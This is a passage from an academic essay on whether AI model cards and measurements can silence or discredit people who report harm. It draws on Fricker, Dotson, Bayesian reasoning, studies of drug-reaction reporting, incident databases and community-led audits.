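But Miragoli doesn't distinguish clearly enough between an asylum application, which is a request, and the story supporting it, which is testimony. A system can register the request correctly without treating the applicant as someone who knows what happened to him, so Negasi may be both quieted and spurned. Similarly, a reference number proves that the company received the woman's complaint, but not that anyone treated her as a source of knowledge.

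Miragoli argues more generally that machine-learning systems treat information as relevant because it is common, and so handle minority experience badly. He compares this with the case of a botany student, adapted from Robin Wall Kimmerer's book *Braiding Sweetgrass*. The student wants to compare two ways of harvesting sweetgrass that Indigenous pickers recommend. An academic committee refuses because scientists already "know" that harvesting damages the plants, and because the pickers are not scientists. Later research proves the committee wrong. Miragoli calls blocking someone's enquiry in this way zetetic injustice, and says it would have been an injustice even if the student's research had supported the committee. A developer could do the same if its benchmark showed no problem and it therefore refused to test a pattern that users had reported.

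Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, apply Fricker's theory to systems that produce text and images. The three researchers, two of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish four kinds of injustice:

- A system repeats prejudice from its training data.
- People deliberately use a system to discredit others.
- A system misrepresents experiences that it lacks the means to interpret.
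- A system gives some groups worse access to knowledge than others.

Kay and colleagues take their example of repeated prejudice from NewsGuard, which gave ChatGPT 100 false narratives to write about in January 2023. ChatGPT repeated 80 of them, including the lie that parents of children killed in the Parkland school shooting were actors. Kay and colleagues point out that this was a simulation, not an actual case of injustice. They argue that an actual case requires people to give the system too much credibility, so that they believe it over the people it contradicts. A model card could lead a manager to disbelieve a complainant in the same way.

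Kay and colleagues mention smothering only once, as a wider effect on people who have become so used to disbelief or misunderstanding that they withhold their testimony entirely. Dotson's concept is broader because it also covers speakers who trim what they say. Neither Miragoli nor Kay and colleagues study how documentation affects complaints, so their work supports the idea that AI can damage people's standing as knowers, but it doesn't show that model cards do.

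### Can researchers measure silence?

*Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, from April 2026, tries to turn a dozen kinds of epistemic injustice into quantities. It defines each one as the shortfall

Δ = |*I*\* − *I*|,

where *I*\* is the ideal condition and *I* is the actual one. For quieting, *I*\* is everything a speaker could contribute and *I* is how much of it the audience takes up. For smothering, *I*\* is what she could share if it were safe and *I* is what she does share. For ordinary testimonial injustice, *I*\* is her reliability and *I* is the credibility she receives. The scheme also covers willful hermeneutical ignorance and contributory injustice, although it credits the latter to Dotson's 2011 paper instead of the one from 2012.

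The definitions are clear and make it possible to compare groups or follow one over time, but they leave out what makes a shortfall unjust. The researchers' example of smothering is creators who censor themselves so that a platform doesn't remove their posts or stop paying for them. If the platform understands those posts completely, as it may, Dotson's condition of incompetence isn't met. A spammer who holds back for fear of removal would also produce a shortfall.

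Smothering is also very hard to count because complaint records contain only what people chose to say.

| | People with a problem to report | Reports | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Employer B | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Both employers have ten reports on file. A developer that used those files as its data would find no difference between the employers and would miss forty people who kept quiet.

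The measure of credibility has a circular version of the same problem, because someone has to decide how reliable the woman at the gate is before calculating how far people underrate her. Suppose an auditor reads the model card, thinks eleven refusals very unlikely, and rates her reliability at 0.1 out of 1. If the manager also gives her a credibility of 0.1, the shortfall is zero and the audit finds no injustice. If the auditor instead checks the gate's log, finds all eleven refusals, and raises her reliability to 0.9, the shortfall becomes 0.8. The first audit would repeat the manager's mistake while appearing to confirm it independently.

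The researchers also use indices from economics to summarise how unevenly a good such as credibility is distributed. The Gini index, for example, adds up the differences between every pair of people:

*G* = Σ*ᵢ*Σ*ⱼ*|*vᵢ* − *vⱼ*| / (2*N*²*v̄*),

where *vᵢ* is the amount that person *i* has, *N* is the number of people and *v̄* is the average amount. It is zero when everyone has the same. Suppose two companies each receive complaints from four people who all deserve a credibility of 0.9.

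| | Credibility the four people receive | Average shortfall | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company X | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Company Y | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

Company X has a perfect Gini index because it disbelieves everyone equally. An auditor who also looked at the shortfalls would notice this, but one who reported only the index would rank the companies in the wrong order.

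The researchers tested their indices in a simulation of 100 users in two groups on a social platform. In one version, the platform repeatedly boosted the influence of one group. In another, it boosted a random half of the users. The random boost made attention more unequal overall, while the boost to one group did more to divide attention along group lines. The researchers conclude that auditors should combine indices, since any single index can miss something important. But the simulation tracked attention and opinions, and its users had no experiences they could withhold, so it offers no evidence that the method can detect smothering.

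The researchers warn that a poor proxy could "distort or obscure the very harm it is meant to diagnose". Their measure would repeat the problem it describes if a company published a low smothering score and then used it to dismiss people who said they had been afraid to complain. It would be more useful for deciding where to ask questions, such as in a workplace with far fewer complaints than its error rates would suggest. To learn what had happened there, someone would still have to interview people who had not complained, and some of them might hold back, especially if their employer had sent the interviewer.

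## When is it fair to trust measurements over testimony?

Measurements can reveal harms that the people affected cannot see. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 60% of men and 70% of equally qualified women. Of the 70 women it rejects in every 100, about 60 would have been rejected even if the tool treated women as it treats men. A rejected woman who blames the tool's bias is therefore probably wrong, while another who suspects nothing may be one of the ten who would otherwise have got an interview. Neither can tell from her own case, but the employer can detect the bias by comparing the results for 1,000 men and 1,000 women, because chance would almost never produce a ten-point gap in groups of that size.

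Testing has revealed bias in real systems that people's reports had not. The accuracy gaps reported in *Gender Shades* became clear only when Buolamwini and Gebru tested facial analysis software on 1,270 people. Nobody had complained about the bias that the National Physical Laboratory found in police facial recognition searches.

People who complain are also an unrepresentative sample of the people harmed. Medicine has the best figures on this. *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* gives an estimate that only 10% of serious drug reactions in the UK, and 2–4% of other reactions, are reported to the authorities. Avery, Anderson and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions*, surveyed 1,362 patients who had reported a side effect to Britain's Yellow Card scheme. Of those who used the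 website, 48% had a degree, compared with 28% of those who posted a paper form. A developer that counted only the complaints on its website would probably hear too little from people with less education. A well-designed test can include people who would never complain.

Some reports are mistaken, too. The woman at the workplace gate might blame face recognition when the real problem is that her pass has expired. In *Privilege Under Review*, Hummel (2026) discusses the philosopher Morten Byskov's condition that people suffer an injustice as knowers only if they know something relevant. Airline passengers, for example, care about landing safely, but this doesn't entitle them to a say in how to fly the plane. Hummel adds that medical AI is meant to do what people can't do unaided, so a well-tested tool may deserve more trust than a doctor or patient on a narrow question.

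A test result is a reason to doubt someone's report only if the result would probably have been different had the report been true. A passenger who can't fly a plane can still report smoke in the cabin, and the airline's excellent safety record would be a poor reason to ignore her.

### How much should a passed test change the manager's mind?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, makes this precise. Suppose the manager starts with a 5% belief that the gate has a serious fault affecting people like the woman, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose too that each independent report of trouble is six times likelier if the fault exists than if it doesn't, so that each one multiplies the odds by six. The developer then runs a test that a sound system passes 95% of the time and that misses a real fault 20% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.95, or about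 0.21. After *n* reports and a passed test,

odds of a fault = (1/19) × 6ⁿ × (0.20/0.95),

and the probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

| Evidence | Odds of a serious fault | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One report | 6 to 19 | 24% |
| Two independent reports | 36 to 19 | 65% |
| Three independent reports | 216 to 19 | 92% |
| Three independent reports and a passed test | 45 to 19 | 71% |
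| Three independent reports and a passed test that left the group out | 216 to 19 | 92% |
| One report that two other people repeat, and a passed test | 1.3 to 19 | 6% |

The passed test is evidence, and a manager who ignored it would be too confident that the gate was faulty. But a 71% chance of a fault doesn't justify dismissing the people who reported it, and a fourth independent report would bring the probability back up to about 93%.

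With only one report and a passed test, he could reasonably think that the gate probably has no serious fault. He can fairly doubt her explanation, but he would still have little reason to doubt that the gate had refused her eleven times. The cause might be a scratched camera or an old photograph on file, which the developer's test would never have detected.

If the test left out people like her, his belief should stay at 92%, because the system would have passed whether or not it worked for them. This assumes that the fault affects only her group, since the test might have caught a fault that affected everyone. A test that included only a handful of people like her would be only slightly better, because results from so few people are very uncertain.

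The reports count in full only if they are independent. If two colleagues repeat what the woman told them, the manager learns nothing new, and his belief should stay at 24%, or 6% after the passed test. People who come forward because of someone else's complaint are a harder case. A colleague who reads about the complaint and then gives her own list of refusals adds evidence, but reading about it may also have led her to notice ordinary errors she would otherwise have forgotten. If this cut the weight of the second and third reports from six to two each, his belief would reach 56% before any test.

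All these figures depend on the ratio of six, which somebody has to judge. A manager who thinks that people like her complain whether or not anything is wrong has in effect set the ratio at one, so even 300 reports would leave his estimate of the chance that something is wrong at 5%. That comes close to what Dotson means by failing to recognise a speaker as a knower. He could do the arithmetic correctly and still wrong her, because his choice of ratio was prejudiced.

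### Can documents make people notice harm?

The manager can't judge how much a passed test shows unless he knows whom it covered, and he may be able to learn that only from the developer's documents, which is a reason to want better ones. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether one kind of document, the datasheet, makes engineers more alert to harm. A datasheet is roughly a model card for a dataset. It describes where the data came from, what it contains and how people should use it.

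Boyd gave an invented assignment to 23 people who worked with machine learning or were learning it. In the assignment, a chain of jewellery shops wanted software to find faces in its security footage, and later to recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. Participants also received 171 sample photographs, which Boyd had chosen so that 89% appeared to show white people and 71% men. She gave 11 participants, picked at random, a datasheet too. All 23 thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned the work, and she noted who raised an ethical problem before she interviewed them.

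Seven of the 11 with a datasheet did so, compared with four of the 12 without one. If datasheets had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance in about one in five such experiments, so the result is encouraging but weak. The datasheet disclosed that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, so it may have worked partly by pointing out a problem rather than by making people think harder.

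Two participants' remarks are more revealing than the totals. One joked through much of the datasheet, dismissing it as irrelevant to the task, until reaching a question about whether anyone had analysed the effect on the people in the photographs. The answer was no, and the participant said "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable", a reaction that a blank space might not have prompted. The other took some comfort from the datasheet's existence, which suggested that "some of the concerns about the data use have obviously been aired", but then questioned its contents at length.

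A less careful reader might have felt reassured and trusted the model too much. Crisan and colleagues worry about this, and want model cards to encourage "productive skepticism", so that people trust a model only as far as their particular use justifies.

The experiment is also six years old. Boyd ran it in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing may have been on participants' minds more than usual. None of the participants was Black. More importantly, noticing a risk in a set of photographs is different from believing a person who complains. The 2025 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, which used stories instead of datasheets, also measured how many harms people could think of, not whom they believed.

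Checklists may be more useful to someone who already has a concern. In 2020 Michael Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 AI practitioners, and concluded that it could give formal backing to employees who had been raising the subject on their own. They studied what practitioners needed and expected, so they could not say whether anyone's concerns received a better response afterwards. Research on data documents has a similar gap. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, an interview study of 14 practitioners at one large technology company, notes that little is known about whether such documents meet the needs of the people who write and use them.

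### What patients feel and clinicians record

People have compared first-hand reports with official records for much longer in medicine than in AI. According to Basch (2010), in *The Missing Patient Voice in Drug-Safety Reporting*, the side effects listed on US drug labels are almost entirely clinicians' impressions of patients' symptoms. He argued that clinicians systematically rate symptoms as milder than patients do, and miss some of them.

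The FDA, the US drug regulator, already regarded patients' own reports as the gold standard when a company wanted to claim on a label that its drug relieved pain. But when researchers suspected that a drug caused pain, clinicians usually still interpreted and recorded it. It is hard to see why patients would be reliable when reporting pain relief but not when reporting new pain.

Newer figures support much of Basch's complaint. Filis, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared clinicians' ratings with patients' questionnaires for 1,566 women having chemotherapy for early-stage breast cancer. Clinicians rated fatigue lower than the patient did in 36% to 54% of cases, depending on the treatment and its stage, but they underrated vomiting in only 4.6% to 10.7%. In *Symptom Monitoring in Ovarian Cancer Patients Treated with PARP Inhibitors*, physicians failed to record patient-reported fatigue in 67.5%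 of cases, compared with 13% for vomiting. Clinicians apparently miss or underrate symptoms most often when only the patient can feel them.

The comparison by Filis and colleagues is less precise than its figures look. Patients described the past week, while clinicians rated the whole period since the last round of treatment, and the researchers had to decide which grade on one scale matched which score on the other. Patients and clinicians also disagreed in both directions. In one group, halfway through treatment, clinicians recorded pain in 14.4% of patients who had reported none, while 22% of patients reported pain that the clinician had not recorded. Filis and colleagues nevertheless write that clinicians overrated symptoms in fewer than 5% of observations.

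A high overall rate of agreement can hide disagreement about severe symptoms when those symptoms are rare. In *Concordance between patient-reported outcomes and CTCAE clinician-reported toxicities during outpatient chemotherapy courses*, a study of routine care, patients and physicians disagreed about severe symptoms in only 27 of 2,076 assessments, or 1.3%. But they both recorded a severe symptom in just one assessment, so when either of them thought a symptom was severe, the other almost never agreed. The disagreement rate was low because in most assessments neither recorded a severe symptom.

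Still, patients are not always right. In *Adverse symptom event reporting by patients vs clinicians*, Basch, Jia and colleagues followed 163 people with lung cancer for an average of a year. Clinicians' ratings of fatigue, nausea and constipation were associated with later death and emergency room visits. Patients' ratings of the same symptoms were not, but they corresponded better to patients' daily health. It therefore makes sense to ask clinicians who is in danger and patients what the treatment is like to live through. Basch and colleagues recommended including both kinds of rating in trials and drug labels.

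Studies in which someone acted on the reports provide better evidence of their value. *Examining the Effectiveness of Electronic Patient-Reported Outcomes in People With Cancer*, a review, describes a study by Basch in which patients who reported their symptoms electronically lived for an average of 31.2 months, against 26.0 months with usual care. Another study in the review found a gain of seven months, and a third found no significant difference. In *Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Alert-Based Interventions in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, a randomised trial of 909 patients, reports of a worsening condition triggered an alert. Patients in the alert group had less fatigue after six months, though uneven follow-up makes the size of the benefit uncertain. These benefits suggest that the reports contained information clinicians did not already have.

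### What patients added to the Yellow Card scheme

Health professionals have been able to report suspected drug reactions through the Yellow Card scheme since 1964, but patients only since October 2005. Avery and colleagues examined the next two years of reports, 5,180 from patients and 20,949 from professionals. They looked for statistical signals, which arise when reports link a drug to a reaction unusually often. If dizziness appears in 2% of all reports but 10% of those about one drug, the drug may be causing it, or it may have many elderly users who would have felt dizzy anyway. A signal is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the drug caused the reaction.

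Adding patients' reports to the professionals' revealed more signals than it obscured. The patients' reports alone produced 649 signals, and the professionals' alone produced 1,939. Combining them created 508 signals that neither set had produced but removed 186 of the professionals' signals, presumably because the extra reports changed which rates looked unusual. The combined reports yielded 47 signals of serious reactions missing from the drugs' official descriptions, while eight such signals from the professionals' reports disappeared.

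Patients' reports also more often described how the reaction had affected the person's life. In a sample that Avery and colleagues read closely, 47% of patients' reports did so, compared with 12% of professionals' reports. Patients wrote about panic, suicidal thoughts and being unable to work or see people normally. Professionals seldom mentioned these effects, although both groups reported serious reactions at nearly the same rate, about 58%. Some patients said that health professionals had been dismissive of their reports, and some wanted a way to report without going through professionals.

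Governments began collecting patients' reports of drug reactions without proof that the reports were always correct. *Pharmacogenetics and adverse drug reports* notes that the British regulator publishes Yellow Card data even though nobody has established that the drug caused each reaction. *Patient-Reported Safety Information* (Härmark, Raine and colleagues, 2016) explains that European Union law now requires systems through which patients can report reactions.

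AI differs from medicine in ways that weaken the comparison. A patient usually knows which drug she took, and each tablet contains the same substance. A rejected job applicant may not know that the employer used AI. Developers also keep changing their models, so ten complaints about one product could concern ten different versions. Drug regulators sort reactions with a standard medical dictionary, which lets them count dizziness across thousands of reports. It would be much harder to count the ways guards can make an employee feel like an intruder.

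The cancer studies also compared patients with clinicians, who were themselves reporting what they saw. The studies are good evidence that experts can't stand in for the people they observe, which should worry a developer that guesses how its users feel. They are much weaker evidence about automated tests. Patients also have an authority over their own pain that few people have over an AI system's faults. The woman at the gate has similar authority when she describes being turned away in front of her colleagues, but the rejected applicant has no such authority when she estimates the hiring tool's bias.

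### How to tell a justified discount from an unjust one

Hummel accepts that prejudice probably affects medical care, but objects that philosophers tend to presume it in particular cases without investigating. A doctor who gives a patient's account little weight may be responding to good evidence. The doctor may also be trusting a computer too readily (automation bias), which can reduce a patient's credibility without any prejudice. Hummel warns that calling too many things epistemic injustice will make the clear cases harder to deal with.

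He doesn't offer a checklist, but his argument and the calculation above suggest four questions:

1. Which part of the complaint does the measurement contradict?
2. Would the result probably have been different if that part were true?
3. On that part, is the measurement more accurate than the person it would overrule?
4. Would the listener treat the same account differently if it came from someone else, or stick to his view whatever new evidence appeared?

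It is fair to discount reports of harm if the measurement contradicts them, could have detected the problem, and is the better guide to it. The discount must also be the right size. A manager whose confidence in the reports falls from 92% to 5%, when the test warrants a fall only to 71%, has discounted them far too much. A discount that excessive suggests prejudice, which Fricker's account of injustice requires but Dotson's account of silencing does not.

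By this test, the employer can fairly doubt the rejected applicant if she says that bias cost her the job. It can also doubt her claim that the tool is biased against women if it has compared 1,000 men with 1,000 women and found no gap. The woman at the gate does much better on the test, because an average of 98% doesn't contradict her account of eleven refusals.

Dividing a complaint into parts also helps with a puzzle that Hummel takes from the philosopher David Coady. If an unjust education has left people ignorant about something, it seems good that others don't believe them about it. Coady prefers to separate the claims people are ignorant about from those on which they are wrongly disbelieved. The woman may be completely wrong about how face recognition works, but her manager would still have no reason to doubt her account of what happened at the gate.

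Kathryn, the patient whose opioid risk score counted against her, has a strong case for being believed, because she was in a good position to know her own past. She would have had a motive to lie if she had misused drugs, so a sufficiently accurate score could have justified some doubt. But Hummel cites critics who say that there is too little evidence to justify the software's wide use and that it still needs independent validation. In one study, patients whom part of the software wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain, so it tended to cast doubt on people with good reason to need relief. The researchers checked the software against a standard screening questionnaire about drug use, which itself relies on what patients say. Hummel concludes that the software's poor accuracy makes this epistemic injustice.

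He then imagines a risk score so accurate that doctors could reasonably follow it and ignore the patient. He thinks that either she would have no relevant knowledge to contribute, or ignoring her would be an injustice that other values, such as better care, might outweigh. This is plausible for a forecast of whether she will become addicted, but much less plausible for whether she has already misused drugs, because she has her own memories of that, however accurate the score is.

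Some parts of a complaint are judgments about what the problem is, rather than predictions or factual claims. Hummel distinguishes deciding what the problem is from finding the best way to solve it, and thinks accuracy matters mainly for the second. Software that monitors prescriptions could gradually make fewer prescriptions the goal, whether or not patients are in less pain. A developer that defines a working gate as one with no more than 2% wrongful refusals has also chosen a goal. No test can show that it is acceptable for the same twenty people to suffer all the wrongful refusals, and those twenty know best what that is like.

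Hummel admits that his own demand for evidence can be unfair. People with fibromyalgia have lasting pain that established tests don't detect, so a doctor who insists on a test result has ruled out their complaint in advance. He still thinks evidence is necessary, but suggests that people stay open to new kinds. It also matters who can collect the evidence. The woman can't examine the gate's log, but her employer can, probably in a few minutes. If the manager won't look, he can't fairly hold the lack of proof against her.

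## How can affected people's reports be put on the record?

The woman at the workplace gate can ask her manager to check the log, but if he refuses, her account may not reach anyone else. It could also be recorded elsewhere, such as in the gate's model card, a public database of AI incidents or a regulator's files. These records differ in who may report, who decides what to include, whether anyone must reply to the person reporting, and whether the developer must then change the model's documentation.

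### More candid and more interactive cards

The smallest change would be to the developer's wording in the model card. The humble technical practices that Widder proposes go further than the usual limitations section, where researchers admit to a small sample but still treat measurement as the only way to find out. In a humble model card, the developer would list the questions the tests can't answer and say where else readers could look. The gate's developer could write that 98% is an average, that no test covered how guards treat people the gate refuses, and that employees who use the gate are the people to ask.

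This takes almost no effort, and a manager who had read it would have little excuse for citing the 98% against her. But the developer still writes every word, and developers who copy one another's risk warnings could copy a humble paragraph too. Widder expects readers to find such statements strange until they become routine, and thinks they may come more easily in talks and conversations. He also wants technical workers to give people with first-hand experience a platform, as experts on the problems they face.

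An interactive model card lets readers contest the model's results. After consulting their ten experts, Crisan and colleagues built a working card for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative, and tried it on 20 analysts without formal training in machine learning. An analyst could contest the model's classification of a sentence she had entered. The card then treated her label as correct and counted the model's as a mistake when it updated its charts. Eighteen of the 20 found this card easier to read and understand than the standard one. Three stressed the value of being able to contest results, and one analyst called it "kind of a check and balance".

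Unusually, a reader's judgement overrides the model's output here. But almost anyone can judge the tone of a sentence, and these were paid participants trying out a prototype, with no complaint of their own. Crisan and colleagues studied whether analysts could use the card, not whether a developer would respond to them. A contested result also doesn't help the next reader unless the developer keeps and publishes it.

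### A section for reported harms

A developer could add a section to the model card that lists harms people have reported. The entry below is invented and continues the gate example.

| Part of the entry | Invented text |
|---|---|
| System | Workplace gate, version 3, at one site |
| Consent | The speaker approved this wording, chose not to give her name and can withdraw the entry at any time. |
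| Her account | "The gate has made me late eleven times. The guards used to say good morning. Now they ask what I'm doing here, in front of people I work with, and I've stopped going out at lunch." |
| What she asks for | "Fix the gate and take the late marks off my record." |
| Developer's answer | The developer accepts that the gate refused her on all eleven mornings, which the log confirms. The 98% in this card is an average and is no reason to doubt her. The developer has no evidence about the guards and does not dispute what she says about them. |
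| Tests | With the photograph on file, the gate refused her in 43 of 60 attempts. With a new photograph, it refused her in 9 of 60. |
| Still in dispute | She believes the gate works badly for women with her skin tone. The developer suspects the camera's position. It has tested only 14 women with a similar skin tone, so it cannot rule out her explanation. |
| Changes | The card now warns employers not to treat a refusal as evidence of lateness or trespass. |

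The entry lets the developer accept one part of her complaint while doubting another. It also records facts that a score would omit, such as the missed lunches. A manager at another company who read it would learn that a gate that is accurate overall can still work badly for one person, and that a new photograph helps but may not be enough, since 9 refusals in 60 is still 15%.

Publishing the entry could expose her, even without her name. Few people at one workplace have been late eleven times, so her colleagues would probably recognise her. The developer could remove the number and the detail about lunch, but that would make the account less useful and less her own. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that some government systems for reporting harmful events accept anonymous or confidential reports, and that a US aviation scheme gives people limited immunity from enforcement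 if they report safety problems. A software developer can't protect her from her employer like this. She should be able to delay publication until she has changed jobs, or to let the developer act on her report without publishing it.

She would also be doing work for the developer, since writing the account, helping with 120 test attempts and checking the final wording could take her a day or more. Widder points out that people harmed by AI often get neither pay nor recognition for describing the harm, while academics may be paid to collect their descriptions. The developer could pay her a fixed rate for her time, whatever it concluded about her complaint. Payment could attract false claims, but the developer could check that the gate had refused her before paying.

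A form can distort what she says, too. If it opens with a menu of "accuracy", "privacy" and "offensive content", she may choose "accuracy" and never mention the guards. However, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a review of how governments and researchers define and record AI incidents, warns that open questions with too little guidance may produce uninformative reports. A sensible form would let her tell the story first and give dates and places afterwards, and would leave the sorting into categories to the staff. The staff should keep the original text, because their categories may turn out to be wrong.

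Large developers would get far too many reports to treat them all this way. If one received 100,000 a year, spending fifteen minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, or the work of about fifteen full-time employees, which a large company could afford but a hobbyist couldn't. Someone with a grudge could also use a language model to write thousands of false reports in an afternoon. The developer would therefore have to check reports before publishing them, group those that describe the same problem, and say how many it had not yet examined. It could publish a genuine report before determining the cause, as drug regulators do.

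A developer is harder to trust with choosing which complaints against its own product to publish, because it could select only the ones it had solved. An outside editor could make the selection, or the developer could publish how many entries it rejected and why. The placement of the reports also matters. Widder observes that when a conference puts lived experience in a separate track, participants can find it hard to see that experience as worthy of the same room. A section on page nine of a card would have the same problem, so the developer should link to it next to the 98%.

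### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database doesn't depend on developers for its entries, because anyone can submit a report. The editors need only "an alleged harm or near harm event", so they can record a claim without first establishing that it is true. In principle, that includes a claim from the woman at the gate.

In practice she would probably have to interest a journalist first, because the database relies heavily on the news. But its submissions also include academic articles, legal filings and social media posts, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had reported more than 70% of the incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with the risks companies disclose to investors, warns that such databases overrepresent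 large AI companies from English-speaking countries.

An entry in the database rarely brings an official public response from the developer or the organisation using the system. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025. The database's editors had been marking reports that contained such a response since 2023. They had marked 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, but 97% of these didn't meet the database's definition. Many recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners or politicians. Others quoted a spokesperson who blamed somebody else. For example, when software for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said that customers could tailor the model to their own practice.

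Only five responses were official. One came from Microsoft after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, and another from a company whose security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The companies said they intended to learn and improve, but did not say what they had learned or what they would do differently. Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that organisations get fuller answers than individuals. Microsoft opened a formal investigation within a month when the victim was an organisation, whereas after Tay it published a blog post. Organisations with lawyers do pose a greater legal risk to a company, but the cases are too few and too different to establish a pattern.

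The database can preserve affected people's own words if they have already organised. AI-generated fake nude images of female students circulated at a high school in New Jersey. The reports on this case include one parent's letter urging others to demand a better response, and a group of parents' account of their dealings with the school. The police had recovered no images, which hampered their investigation, but the parents' accounts still went on the record. The incident led to calls for new laws.

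Public records of this kind matter because developers can't detect everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They add that some harms are spread so thinly that only the people affected can reveal them. For example, if a gate turned away one employee at each of 300 workplaces, no employer would see a pattern.

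However, developers don't have to change a model card when an incident is entered in the database. Sidhu and colleagues describe a proposal for incident reports to include the system's model card, so that investigators have the technical details. Nothing comparable requires the developer to add the incident to the card. Rao and colleagues built a drafting tool that includes recorded incidents in a model's risk report, but developers can choose whether to use it.

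### Flaw reports and community-led audits

Software companies have long accepted reports of security holes from outsiders, and some pay for them. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI developers should also accept outside reports, covering a much wider range of flaws. They proposed a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a shared system for passing each report to every developer whose models might have the same flaw. Sharing reports matters because a trick that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's.

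A flaw report is most useful when the recipient can reproduce the problem. This suits a researcher who has found a sentence that a toxicity scorer wrongly flags, even if she hasn't been harmed herself. The woman at the gate could report the refusals, but a developer's security team would probably send her complaint about the guards back to her employer, because their behaviour isn't a flaw in the model. Legal protection for researchers wouldn't necessarily help an employee who fears for her job.

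Community-led audits start from the people affected instead of the product. The Eticas Foundation, which investigates algorithms with civil society groups, found that even experienced campaigners often don't know how AI systems work, and so have trouble describing or challenging the harm these systems cause. It developed its audits to overcome that barrier. *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2021) addresses the same difficulty with the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, a set of printed and online aids for questioning officials.

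The toolkit came out of Seattle, where a 2017 law made the city list its surveillance technologies, report on each one's effects, and invite public comments before the city council decided whether to approve it. Residents could therefore comment but often lacked the technical knowledge to do so well. Krafft and colleagues spent a year designing the toolkit with three civil rights organisations. They also paid three panels of activists for racial justice, immigrants' rights and former prisoners' rights to criticise drafts.

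A flowchart in the toolkit helps people work out whether a technology is an automated decision system. A map and a worksheet show who makes and runs it, and separate what the vendor promises from what could go wrong. The questionnaire lists questions for officials, such as whether anyone other than the manufacturer has tested the system's accuracy, and how its users learn to recognise and resolve errors. The organisations wanted the questions to be hard but answerable, not merely embarrassing. The question about errors would have been useful before the gate was installed, because nobody seems to have told the guards that it makes mistakes.

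Krafft and colleagues tested the finished toolkit in a one-hour online meeting with local civil rights groups. Participants had no difficulty applying it to software that assesses defendants before trial, a face-recognition product and a COVID contact-tracing app. Most said the questionnaire would be very useful, and two who were working on state campaigns said it would inform their work. This shows that the materials are usable, but Krafft and colleagues didn't track whether officials answered the questions or changed any decision.

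The toolkit helps people who already have something to say make officials reply in public, but it doesn't collect testimony. This can work in a city that holds hearings on its technology, but an employee has no such hearing where they can question the company that made the gate.

### Evaluations built with affected people

Affected people can also help decide what developers measure. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), all at Google, borrow a distinction from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink is that someone closed one eye, while a thick description explains what the wink meant. The researchers argue that most tests of how AI images portray cultures are thin. For example, a test may count skin tones in a place where skin tone doesn't distinguish one group from another.

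The researchers recruited 15 people in India and 11 each in Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Participants wrote requests for images of their own cultures, commented individually on the results, and then discussed them in workshops that lasted about four hours. The researchers deliberately let participants define a "good" representation, and identified five kinds of judgement from the discussions.

| Kind of judgement | What participants looked for | Example |
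|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Mistakes about a real object | The model could not draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower correctly. |
| Missingness | Absence of things they expected | Images of Sri Lanka, an island, had no beaches. |
| Specificity | Details of their own culture and not a similar one | A Pakistani participant found the long dresses and hijabs more Arab than Pakistani. |
| Coherence | People and things that belong together | Women wore jewellery at a Pakistani press club, where women go to protest. |
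| Connotations | What an image suggests about people | Every man in the images of Pakistan had a beard. |

A thin test can handle the first kind, because a picture of the Lotus Tower can be compared with the real one. Judging the others takes knowledge that an outsider wouldn't have. The press club picture contains no factual error that a computer could check, but it shows a political protest as what the participant called a picnic.

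The workshops also showed that members of a community can disagree about how it should be represented. In Pakistan, participants disagreed about whether images should show tidy streets, to counter stereotypes, or keep the electricity poles and stray cats. A woman from Kashmir said that what counts as diversity in the West, such as including Muslim women in hijabs, would show only the majority where she lives. A developer that had consulted only one of these people could have claimed the community's approval for images that other members disliked.

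Thick evaluation is slow, and developers like tests they can run on every new model. *TALES* (2025) combines the two approaches for stories written by language models. Participants from across India helped create a list of the ways the stories misrepresent their cultures, and expert annotators then applied it on a larger scale. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) automates more of the process. Communities help write the scoring guide, and an AI model does the scoring.

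But a scoring guide can contain only what people managed to put into words. Several of the South Asian participants knew that an image was wrong but could say only that "there's a vibe". Once the guide exists, the developer also has less reason to consult them again. Widder warns that participation fails if people have no say in its terms and no promise of continued involvement. Qadri and colleagues gave participants a good deal of say in the terms, but left to future work how the results should change the product.

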